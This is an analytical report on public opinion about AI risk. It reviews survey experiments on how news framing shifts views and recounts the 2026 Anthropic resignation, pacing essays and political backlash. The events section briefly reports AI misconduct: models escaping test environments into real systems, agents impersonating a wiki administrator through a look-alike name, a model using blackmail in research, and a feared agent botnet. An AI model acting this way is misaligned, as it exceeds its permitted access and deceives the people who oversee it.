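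Many people who use AI often or say they know a lot about it are still worried. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more excited (44% against 12%). People who feel well informed seem to have stronger opinions in both directions, though they rated their own knowledge and may overestimate it.

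Staff at AI companies are the people most familiar with AI. Anthropic surveyed its own employees and American adults in August, before the events of early September, for *The AI expectations gap* (October 16, 2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

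The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI will improve. Employees of a leading laboratory may know about models that the public has not seen, and they watch each generation replace the last. They also chose to work there, many presumably because they already expected AI to become very powerful, and they gain financially if it does. Employees who did not respond may have been less confident. Staff at other AI companies may hold different views, so the result should not be taken to represent the whole industry.

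People can hope that AI will help medical research and still doubt that it will make a Nobel-level discovery, since it can assist scientists for decades without making a great discovery of its own. The mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026 support the employees' forecast, although there is no Nobel prize in mathematics. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may be more frightened of AI than a member of the public who thinks such predictions are exaggerated.

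## What changes minds: survey experiments and message tests

Polls show that frequent users of AI are less pessimistic about it, but they don't show whether using AI reassures people. The same problem applies to every framing. Someone who reads a lot about human extinction may worry because of what she reads, or she may read it because she was already worried. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning what each participant reads.

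### What random assignment can show

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant, for example, to read an article about extinction or to read nothing. Because the assignment is random, a large group of readers will closely resemble a large group of non-readers in age, politics and earlier opinions. If the readers are then more worried than the non-readers, the article is very probably the reason.

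Comparing people's answers before and after they read something is less reliable. For a pilot survey in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit, asked 250 people nine questions about AI, showed each of them one of five short definitions and then asked the same questions again. The answers improved, and the institute concluded that seeing a definition was enough to improve understanding. But the survey had no control group that answered twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions a second time.

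Random assignment also makes opt-in panels more useful for experiments than for polls. The volunteers assigned to read an article are unusual in the same ways as those who aren't, so the difference between the two groups' answers still shows the article's effect, at least on people like them.

A single reading session is a poor substitute for months of news. Participants read because someone pays them to, and they answer questions minutes later. In ordinary life people skip articles, hear the other side and meet the same claim dozens of times. An experiment may therefore exaggerate the effect of one article, which is still fresh in people's minds, and miss the effect of a long campaign. Some effects do last, though. The political scientist Alexander Coppock and his colleagues reported in 2018 that part of the effect of newspaper opinion articles remained a month later. What participants have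 already heard also matters. By 2024 they had been exposed to a year of warnings about extinction, so an experiment could measure only the added effect of a few more.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The most direct test of the distraction hypothesis comes from Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, who ran three experiments with 10,800 different people in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not choose them later to fit the results.

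Participants read five headlines with their opening lines. Some saw only headlines about existential risk, some only headlines about immediate risks, and some only headlines about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways:

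- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Headlines about existential risk raised readers' average rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average would rise by 0.25 if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest stayed the same.

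If these headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table shows how they changed, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
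| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably have passed that test by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to account for the number of tests.

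Only one of the seven results favours the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower than the control group did. The p-value was below 0.01 before the adjustment and 0.051 after it, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold so narrowly that the result deserved a second look. In Study 3, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

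However, Study 3 did not exactly repeat Study 2. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one statement about immediate risks instead of all of them. If the headlines distracted only British readers, Study 3 would not have detected the effect.

The impact ratings are also odd. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, although the question told them to suppose that the outcome had happened. Many people probably gave low marks to outcomes they found far-fetched, rather than believing that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased decisions or lost jobs. The only sign of distraction therefore appeared in what may be the least trustworthy of the three ratings.

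The other six results are in the opposite direction, and the increase in Study 1 is too large to attribute to chance. Perhaps a frightening headline makes people think worse of AI in general. But the increases in Study 3 were small and not statistically significant after the adjustment, so the safest conclusion is that reading about extinction has little effect on concern about present harms.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. It doesn't test other versions. For example, a newspaper may run a story about extinction in place of one about a faulty benefits system, and readers who never hear about that system can't worry about it. The control group read no headlines, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of adding stories about extinction, not of replacing other stories with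 them.

The ratings also don't make participants choose between the two kinds of risk. A participant can give both nine out of ten, but money and legislative time are limited. A survey of readers can't settle Natasha Lennard's charge that executives use talk of doom to escape awkward questions, because that charge is about what executives and reporters do. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition and for AI policies in their earlier studies, but their test of distraction relies on the ratings.

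### Humanlike wording and alarming content

Critics in the ethics tradition expect humanlike language about AI to mislead readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave American volunteers packets of explanatory articles, seven or eight pages long, about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the packets used humanlike wording and half avoided it. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". The final sample was 815 people, after the researchers removed those who failed a reading test.

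Humanlike wording made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, it changed people's views of AI's effect on society, of safety testing and of the danger of losing control by about 0.03 points or less on five-point scales. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, by factors of roughly four to nine. The result for the remaining measure, about whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

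Hou and colleagues gave people either a humanlike or a plain packet on language models and compared how each person's answers changed. On AI's effect on society, the changes were identical in the two groups. Comparing only the final answers would have suggested that humanlike wording makes people like AI, because there was a large gap between the groups before they read anything, despite random assignment. People assigned to the humanlike packet initially rated AI's effect at 2.20, while those assigned to the plain packet rated it at 1.84.

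The content of a text mattered much more. Another 97 participants read an openly alarming packet, which Hou and colleagues labelled "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and research by Anthropic in which a model used blackmail. Average ratings of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37.

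Hou and colleagues tested the alarming packet only by comparing readers' answers before and after reading it, the method that weakened the FrameWorks pilot. But readers of the four neutral packets can serve as a control group. Their ratings rose slightly, by about 0.10 and 0.18 on the two questions, so the alarming packet lowered each rating by about half a point relative to the neutral packets.

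The same comparison changes the result on loss of control, where the alarming packet probably left readers about 0.4 points more worried than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues call this result inconclusive because those readers' agreement with statements about losing control fell only from 3.21 to 3.07. But the second questionnaire used more extreme statements than the first, including one that people might be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell by about 0.55 among readers of the neutral packets, who saw the same statements.

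When participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, the packet hardly changed the rankings of users and developers. In Entman's terms, it affected people's judgement of AI without giving them a new account of the cause. A campaigner who wants the public to hold companies liable would presumably have to argue for that separately.

People who read the alarming packet also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is below the 3 they require even for moderate evidence.

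Wording may matter more for other questions or readers. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports two experiments in Germany on trust in AI as a source of scientific information. Among 862 people who read a news-style article, machinelike wording increased trust. Among 868 who talked to a chatbot, humanlike cues made it seem more like a companion, which indirectly improved their opinion of it. Critics of humanlike language may therefore have more reason to worry about how companies design chatbots than about how reporters describe them. Hou and colleagues also point out that an effect too small to detect in one session could build up over years of reading, or matter because so many people read about AI.

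### Promises, dangers and the race with China

Optimistic messages also shift opinion, though perhaps less than pessimistic ones. In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave Americans one of two mock news articles of just over 400 words, or no article. Both covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The optimistic article described better diagnoses and personal tuition, while the pessimistic one described errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write.

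Palm and colleagues then asked how AI would affect these areas and quality of life. On a seven-point scale, the optimistic article raised the average answer by 0.40 and the pessimistic one lowered it by 0.80. The pessimistic article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 and reduced trust in science in general, while the optimistic article changed neither.

The comparison with the control group is less reliable than the comparison between the two articles. Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read and so was not screened this way. The control group had 1,330 people, while 829 read the optimistic article and 877 read the pessimistic one. If the screening accounts for much of the difference in group size, the remaining readers were more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, and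 their opinions may have differed for that reason. Both groups of readers were screened the same way, and they ended up 1.2 points apart.

To compare studies that used different scales, one can express each shift as a share of its scale's full range.

| What people read | Opinion measured | Shift | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines on existential risk (Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3) | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.25 | 6% |
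| Optimistic article (Palm and colleagues) | AI's effect on jobs, health and other areas | +0.40 | 7% |
| Pessimistic article (Palm and colleagues) | The same | −0.80 | 13% |
| Alarming packet (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society | −0.40 | 10% |
| Humanlike wording (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society | +0.03 | under 1% |

A 400-word article shifted people's views about as much as eight pages did, so more text did not reliably produce a larger shift. This is probably partly because the questions differed. Palm and colleagues asked about the subjects their articles had covered, whereas people who read the alarming packet about catastrophes were asked about AI in general.

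A single sentence changes opinions much less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, Bingaman and colleagues told some people that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and others that it could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

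Real articles about AI often describe both its promise and its danger. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) tested this combination on students at an American university. An article with both frames produced stronger positive emotions, but neither frame had any other clear effect on what the students felt or thought about AI. One positive result among many tests could be due to chance. If the effect is real, optimists would do better to mention people's fears than to ignore them.

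Whether optimism weakens support for regulation seems to depend on the subject. The general article by Palm and colleagues had no such effect. But in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The positive information lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. Lobbyists may therefore find specific promises more useful than general praise.

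Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most direct test of the argument about China for a report published in January 2019, in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some participants read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. Zhang and Dafoe then asked participants about investing more in military AI and about cooperating with China.

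The appeal to stay ahead had little effect. All respondents had already read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning, so the appeal may have added little. The warning with Musk's quotation cut agreement with military investment by 27%, while the one with Hawking's had no clear effect. Both mentioned catastrophic war, so the difference must come from the speaker, the rest of the wording or chance. None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation. Respondents did not treat the two policies as opposites, since 29% of those who wanted to cooperate with China also wanted more investment in military AI.

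A more recent study measured which optimistic arguments appeal to American voters, but not whether they change anyone's mind. Toscano and Stone (2026) wrote *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. They showed voters real statements without naming the speakers. Sam Altman's claim that AI will speed up science did best among the optimistic statements, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. A call by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, to cut red tape so that American companies win had 35% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation divided voters almost evenly, 32% to 31%.

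These results fit the polls in which medical research was the public's greatest hope for AI. They also suggest that Andreessen's moral language wins over few people who are not already optimists. But he made several claims at once, including that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created, and a voter might have objected to any of them. Pope Leo XIV came first, with 60% agreeing that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment". That is hard to disagree with, so its popularity reveals little about what policies people want.

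### Which messages would make people act?

People can rate AI lower without acting on it, so Toscano and Stone tried to get closer to behaviour by asking how a candidate's position would affect people's votes in 2026. They randomly assigned the candidate a party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Liability attracted both Trump and Harris voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about limiting state regulation, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked it.

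Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt", because people are bad at predicting what would change their vote. The positions were also not equally appealing, since a candidate who wants to protect children from companies sounds good whatever the technology. Voters who heard about one position did not have to weigh it against a candidate's views on taxes or immigration.

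*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 campaign messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about inequality and mental health did badly, and those about existential risk came last.

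The method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one persuasive, but it measures only how the messages compare with one another. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often, whether all 18 messages would prompt them to contact their representative or none would. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. Their focus groups give reason to doubt that people would act, since participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

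With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also sharply lower a theme's average. In mental health, excluding a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality raised the theme's score to zero. Existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract and Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary for a wider audience, both call it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

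The researchers had a stake in the answer because they want to mobilize the public to demand AI regulation. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They fear extinction themselves, so they had no obvious wish to find that the subject puts people off. But they present the survey as support for a strategy they had already argued for on other grounds, in which campaigners would talk about jobs and children, win safety testing and independent audits, and then use those measures against catastrophic risks too. This might work, though the survey did not test it. It might also backfire if voters felt that campaigners had used their children's safety to draw attention to something else.

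Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential risk did poorly because people shut out reminders of death, though they admit they have no direct evidence of this for AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues count against a strong version of this explanation, because people who read about catastrophe became more worried and so evidently took in at least some of what they read. All three studies fit the weaker claim that warnings of extinction can change what people believe about AI, but that other subjects give them more reason to act.

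In the survey by Toscano and Stone, voters were about equally likely to want AI companies held liable for misuse, present harm and loss of control. The share was 70% if a system gave instructions to a terrorist, 70% if it persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. All three examples have victims whom voters can picture, unlike a general warning of extinction, so how concrete a message is may matter more than which framing it uses.

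To test that idea, researchers would have to vary the framing and the amount of detail separately and compare each version with a control group. FrameWorks Institute used control groups in its main experiments, which tested messages about bias on 7,867 Americans. But it ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, and its messages described AI as a way of finding patterns in data, which no longer sounds like today's AI. It also accepted p-values below 0.05 for individual comparisons and considered those up to 0.10 when looking for broader patterns. With many messages and many questions, false positives are likely at those thresholds.

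The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues is newer, but it still predates the attack on Hugging Face and came eleven months before Jacob Coxon's warning. That warning spread far more widely than their results would suggest. Their survey messages were about a sentence long and had no named speaker, whereas Coxon had just resigned from a leading AI company.

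## September 2026: a resignation and the argument that followed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within a week, the heads of three leading AI companies had backed slower progress and President Donald Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. People on each side soon accused the other side of running an organised campaign.

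### The weeks before

That summer, according to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. A few days before Coxon resigned, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, writes that the agents impersonated one of the site's administrators, using a name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a nearly identical Latin one.

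In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter calling for ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stressed that preparing the option to slow down is different from slowing down at once, and noted that the best-known researchers had signed at a higher rate than other staff. On September 2, six days before Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had mentioned the letter in a blog post and promised to "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would help.

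### What Coxon said, and who agreed

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he resigned because he feared recursive self-improvement, which he expected to produce superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power.

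*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work genuine but too weak for the pressure they were under. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had described much the same trap in their 2013 model of an AI race, and Coxon was now describing it from experience inside an AI company.

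The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was "correct" that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best", but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He differed from Coxon on the company's conduct, since Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly.

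This reply shocked the computer scientist Cal Newport more than the resignation did. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled an engineer who had left OpenAI and was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Former employees had made such claims before, but Hubinger was still in charge of the work he was describing. Hubinger's estimate is still one man's judgement, and it doesn't show how many of his colleagues would give a similar number.

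Coxon is unlikely to have been promoting his employer. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's value because he left before he fully owned any of his equity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before it would have vested. He did gain fame, and Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, pointed out that a Wikipedia article about him appeared the day after his post.

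Some reporters were unimpressed. A reporter for Fortune (2026) began a September 10 article with "Another day, another doomsday AI post." But weary and mocking articles still reported the warning, and they gave Coxon a standing that earlier coverage had rarely given campaigners and other outsiders.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He conceded that it had done little economic damage, but he worried about what more capable agents would do if they were just as badly aligned. Within six to twelve months, he wrote, a swarm of such agents might be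 able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
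- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so governments would have to help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

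Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023 and still thought it would have made little sense. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. He thought the models of 2026 were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing did not mean companies would stop training models.

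Amodei's essay also uses every framing at once. He began with the diseases that AI might cure and recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The optimism is part of his case for a slower pace, which he presents as the way to get the benefits safely.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has less to lose from a slowdown than a rival that is trying to catch up. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, and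 it applies mostly to the second step, where companies would help set limits for one another. Outside evaluators would be a check on Anthropic too, provided they were free to publish their findings.

### The president calls it a hoax

On September 13, while visiting Ireland, Trump described people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force. The next day he published six posts about AI on his network, Truth Social. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". According to *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report in RTL Today, he compared the fear to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia. He said America could not afford to lose the AI race to China, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a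 strong and smart president.

Trump's posts serve all four of Entman's framing functions. He defines the problem as opposition to AI and data centres, attributes it to a "SICK conspiracy", judges the opponents to be traitors, and proposes to keep building under his leadership as the remedy. Capability optimists such as Marc Andreessen had already made the argument about China, but Trump added the claim that people who disagreed were part of a plot.

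Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Critics who suspect AI companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out would answer that the rules would not bankrupt the companies. Trump and these critics both distrust the executives' motives, but they make opposite assumptions about how regulation would affect the companies' profits. The executives could also be frightened, which would explain why they would ask for rules that hurt them.

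*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed the president, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Trump also claimed, without giving a source, that Xi Jinping had declared that his government would not obstruct AI in China. A day earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published a warning that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order. He singled out the hacking abilities of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Chen was using the misuse framing, with American companies as the suppliers of the technology that could be misused.

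Share prices fell as the alarm spread, and the White House soon moved away from the president's position. On September 29 Trump signed an accord with AI companies that recommended steps similar to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators.

### Confirmation, delusion or distraction

People who already feared losing control of AI took the week as confirmation, since a researcher had quit, a senior colleague had agreed with him, and their chief executive had then asked for a slower pace. But the three men's actions were not independent evidence, because they worked at the same company, talked to many of the same people and had seen the same incidents over the summer.

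The writer Andrew Sharp drew the opposite conclusion from the same statements. In *Some of All Fears*, published on September 18, Sharp (2026) described AI's leaders as "zealous ideologues" with high IQs and little experience of the world outside San Francisco. He thought they were sincere rather than selling something, but mistaken. He argued that their fears spread because they publicised all the evidence that seemed to confirm those fears and left out the qualifications. He called the Hugging Face attack "interesting" but said its consequences were very limited.

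Sharp's best points are that launching a nuclear weapon requires several people, that biological weapons are very hard to make, and that most large companies keep backups disconnected from any network. He also noted that in 2019 Amodei was among the OpenAI researchers who thought GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release, and that in 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. These early alarms are a reason to discount Amodei's next one somewhat.

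Sharp also called the fears unfalsifiable, which is less fair to the September essay. Its warning about a botnet has a deadline of September 2027 at the latest, but concerns only what agents could do by then. An uneventful year would therefore not refute it, though testers could check for the ability on simulated networks. Sharp's list of safeguards does not cover this scenario, since hijacking ordinary computers requires neither a warhead nor a pathogen.

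The least common of the three readings in September was that the episode was a distraction. Natasha Lennard said so outright. Moody came close on September 9, when he complained that talk of agents "going rogue" was good for headlines but hid important issues. OpenAI, for example, had apparently known about the wiki incident for months without telling anyone, and a reader who pictures a rebellious machine may not ask why the company kept quiet. Moody still treated the incidents themselves as worrying, and his own headline described researchers as increasingly concerned. He found the wording misleading, because it shifts attention from the company to its software.

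### Who was behind the backlash?

Over the next two weeks, many accounts on X attacked people who warn about AI, often claiming that rich donors or AI companies were paying for the warnings. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that criticises AI companies, tried to find out where these attacks came from. He published the results in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* on September 25 in the newsletter Model Republic (Johnston, 2026).

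Johnston used keyword searches, with help from AI tools, to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its donors fund research on AI risk. Other posts linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the evaluator METR, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. People had made all these arguments before, but each became much more frequent right after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay prompted the attacks on METR, which Amodei had named as an example of an outside evaluator.

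He concludes that accounts with links to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives produced and amplified much of the backlash. He names two political groups affiliated with the industry, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and a third, the Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. He also names Andreessen's firm, which pays for some of this advocacy, and the technology podcast *All-In*. The White House took part directly by reposting a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

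Johnston looked for accounts that promoted a particular narrative and then counted how often they did so. His counts can show which of those accounts promoted it most, but not what share of all criticism of AI safety on X came from people with industry links, because thousands of users with small followings may have posted once or twice each. To measure that share, he would have needed a random sample of all posts on the subject.

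The timing is also weaker evidence of coordination than it looks, because critics would post more after a famous resignation whether they were coordinating or reacting to the news independently. Supporters of AI safety presumably posted far more that week too. Shared instructions, payments for particular posts, or the same unusual wording from many accounts would be much better evidence.

Johnston's position matters most where he had to use judgement. He treats the claim that liability law is enough as a line of attack, but it is also an ordinary policy view, and Steven Pinker holds a version of it. Someone who agreed with Pinker might have left out posts making that claim. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to spread the message about AI risk, and writes that the accusation of running a campaign fits both sides, but he analyzed only one. If he had started from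 posts that praised Coxon, he would probably have found a similar network of accounts with shared donors and employers.

His finding that groups with industry funding joined in heavily is still credible, because he names them and their interests are fairly open. He also reports heavy posting by critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype. So industry groups amplified the backlash, but it would probably have happened without them.

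### Who was behind the warning?

The technology publication Pirate Wires made the reverse accusation on September 24. Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation, according to the text copied to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026). Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

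If a publicist only arranged interviews for Coxon after he suddenly became famous, that is ordinary work, though his denial would be misleading if he made it after the firm started helping him. The claim about Soares, which rests on a single anonymous source, is more serious because it would mean that the firm knew about the resignation beforehand and prepared for it. Neither claim shows that anybody paid Coxon, wrote his post or persuaded him to resign.

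The view counts suggest how much a publicist could have contributed. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by September 9, according to Axios, and more than 150 million when Fortune wrote about it on September 10. Johnston puts the count at 173 million on September 25. About two thirds of those views came within roughly a day, and almost seven eighths within two days, when the interviews had barely begun. The interviews may have kept the story in the news, but they can't explain most of the post's reach. To show that someone engineered that reach, Pirate Wires would need evidence that well-known people agreed beforehand to share the post.

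These numbers also overstate the audience. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views, and many people will have scrolled past without reading.

Both charges may be partly true. Advocates of AI safety employ publicists, and technology investors fund groups that oppose regulation. People on either side can still believe the arguments that others are paid to promote. About half of respondents to Politico's September poll thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, so talk of a plot had not persuaded most of the public by mid-month.

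### The second essay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which moved from general steps to an outline for legislation. Lotz (2026) reported on it the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wanted laws that require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. He also wanted a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the most advanced AI. By then, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, as he had promised in September.

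He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits. He also believed companies could build it safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever ceased to believe that.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

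StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader replied that, besides the delay, Anthropic was making another sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's abilities to safety work.

Others who fear a loss of control wanted more. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, called the essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland (2026) disagreed with Amodei on two main points in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they doubt that slowing down in one country could be enough. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China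 that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they think America should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

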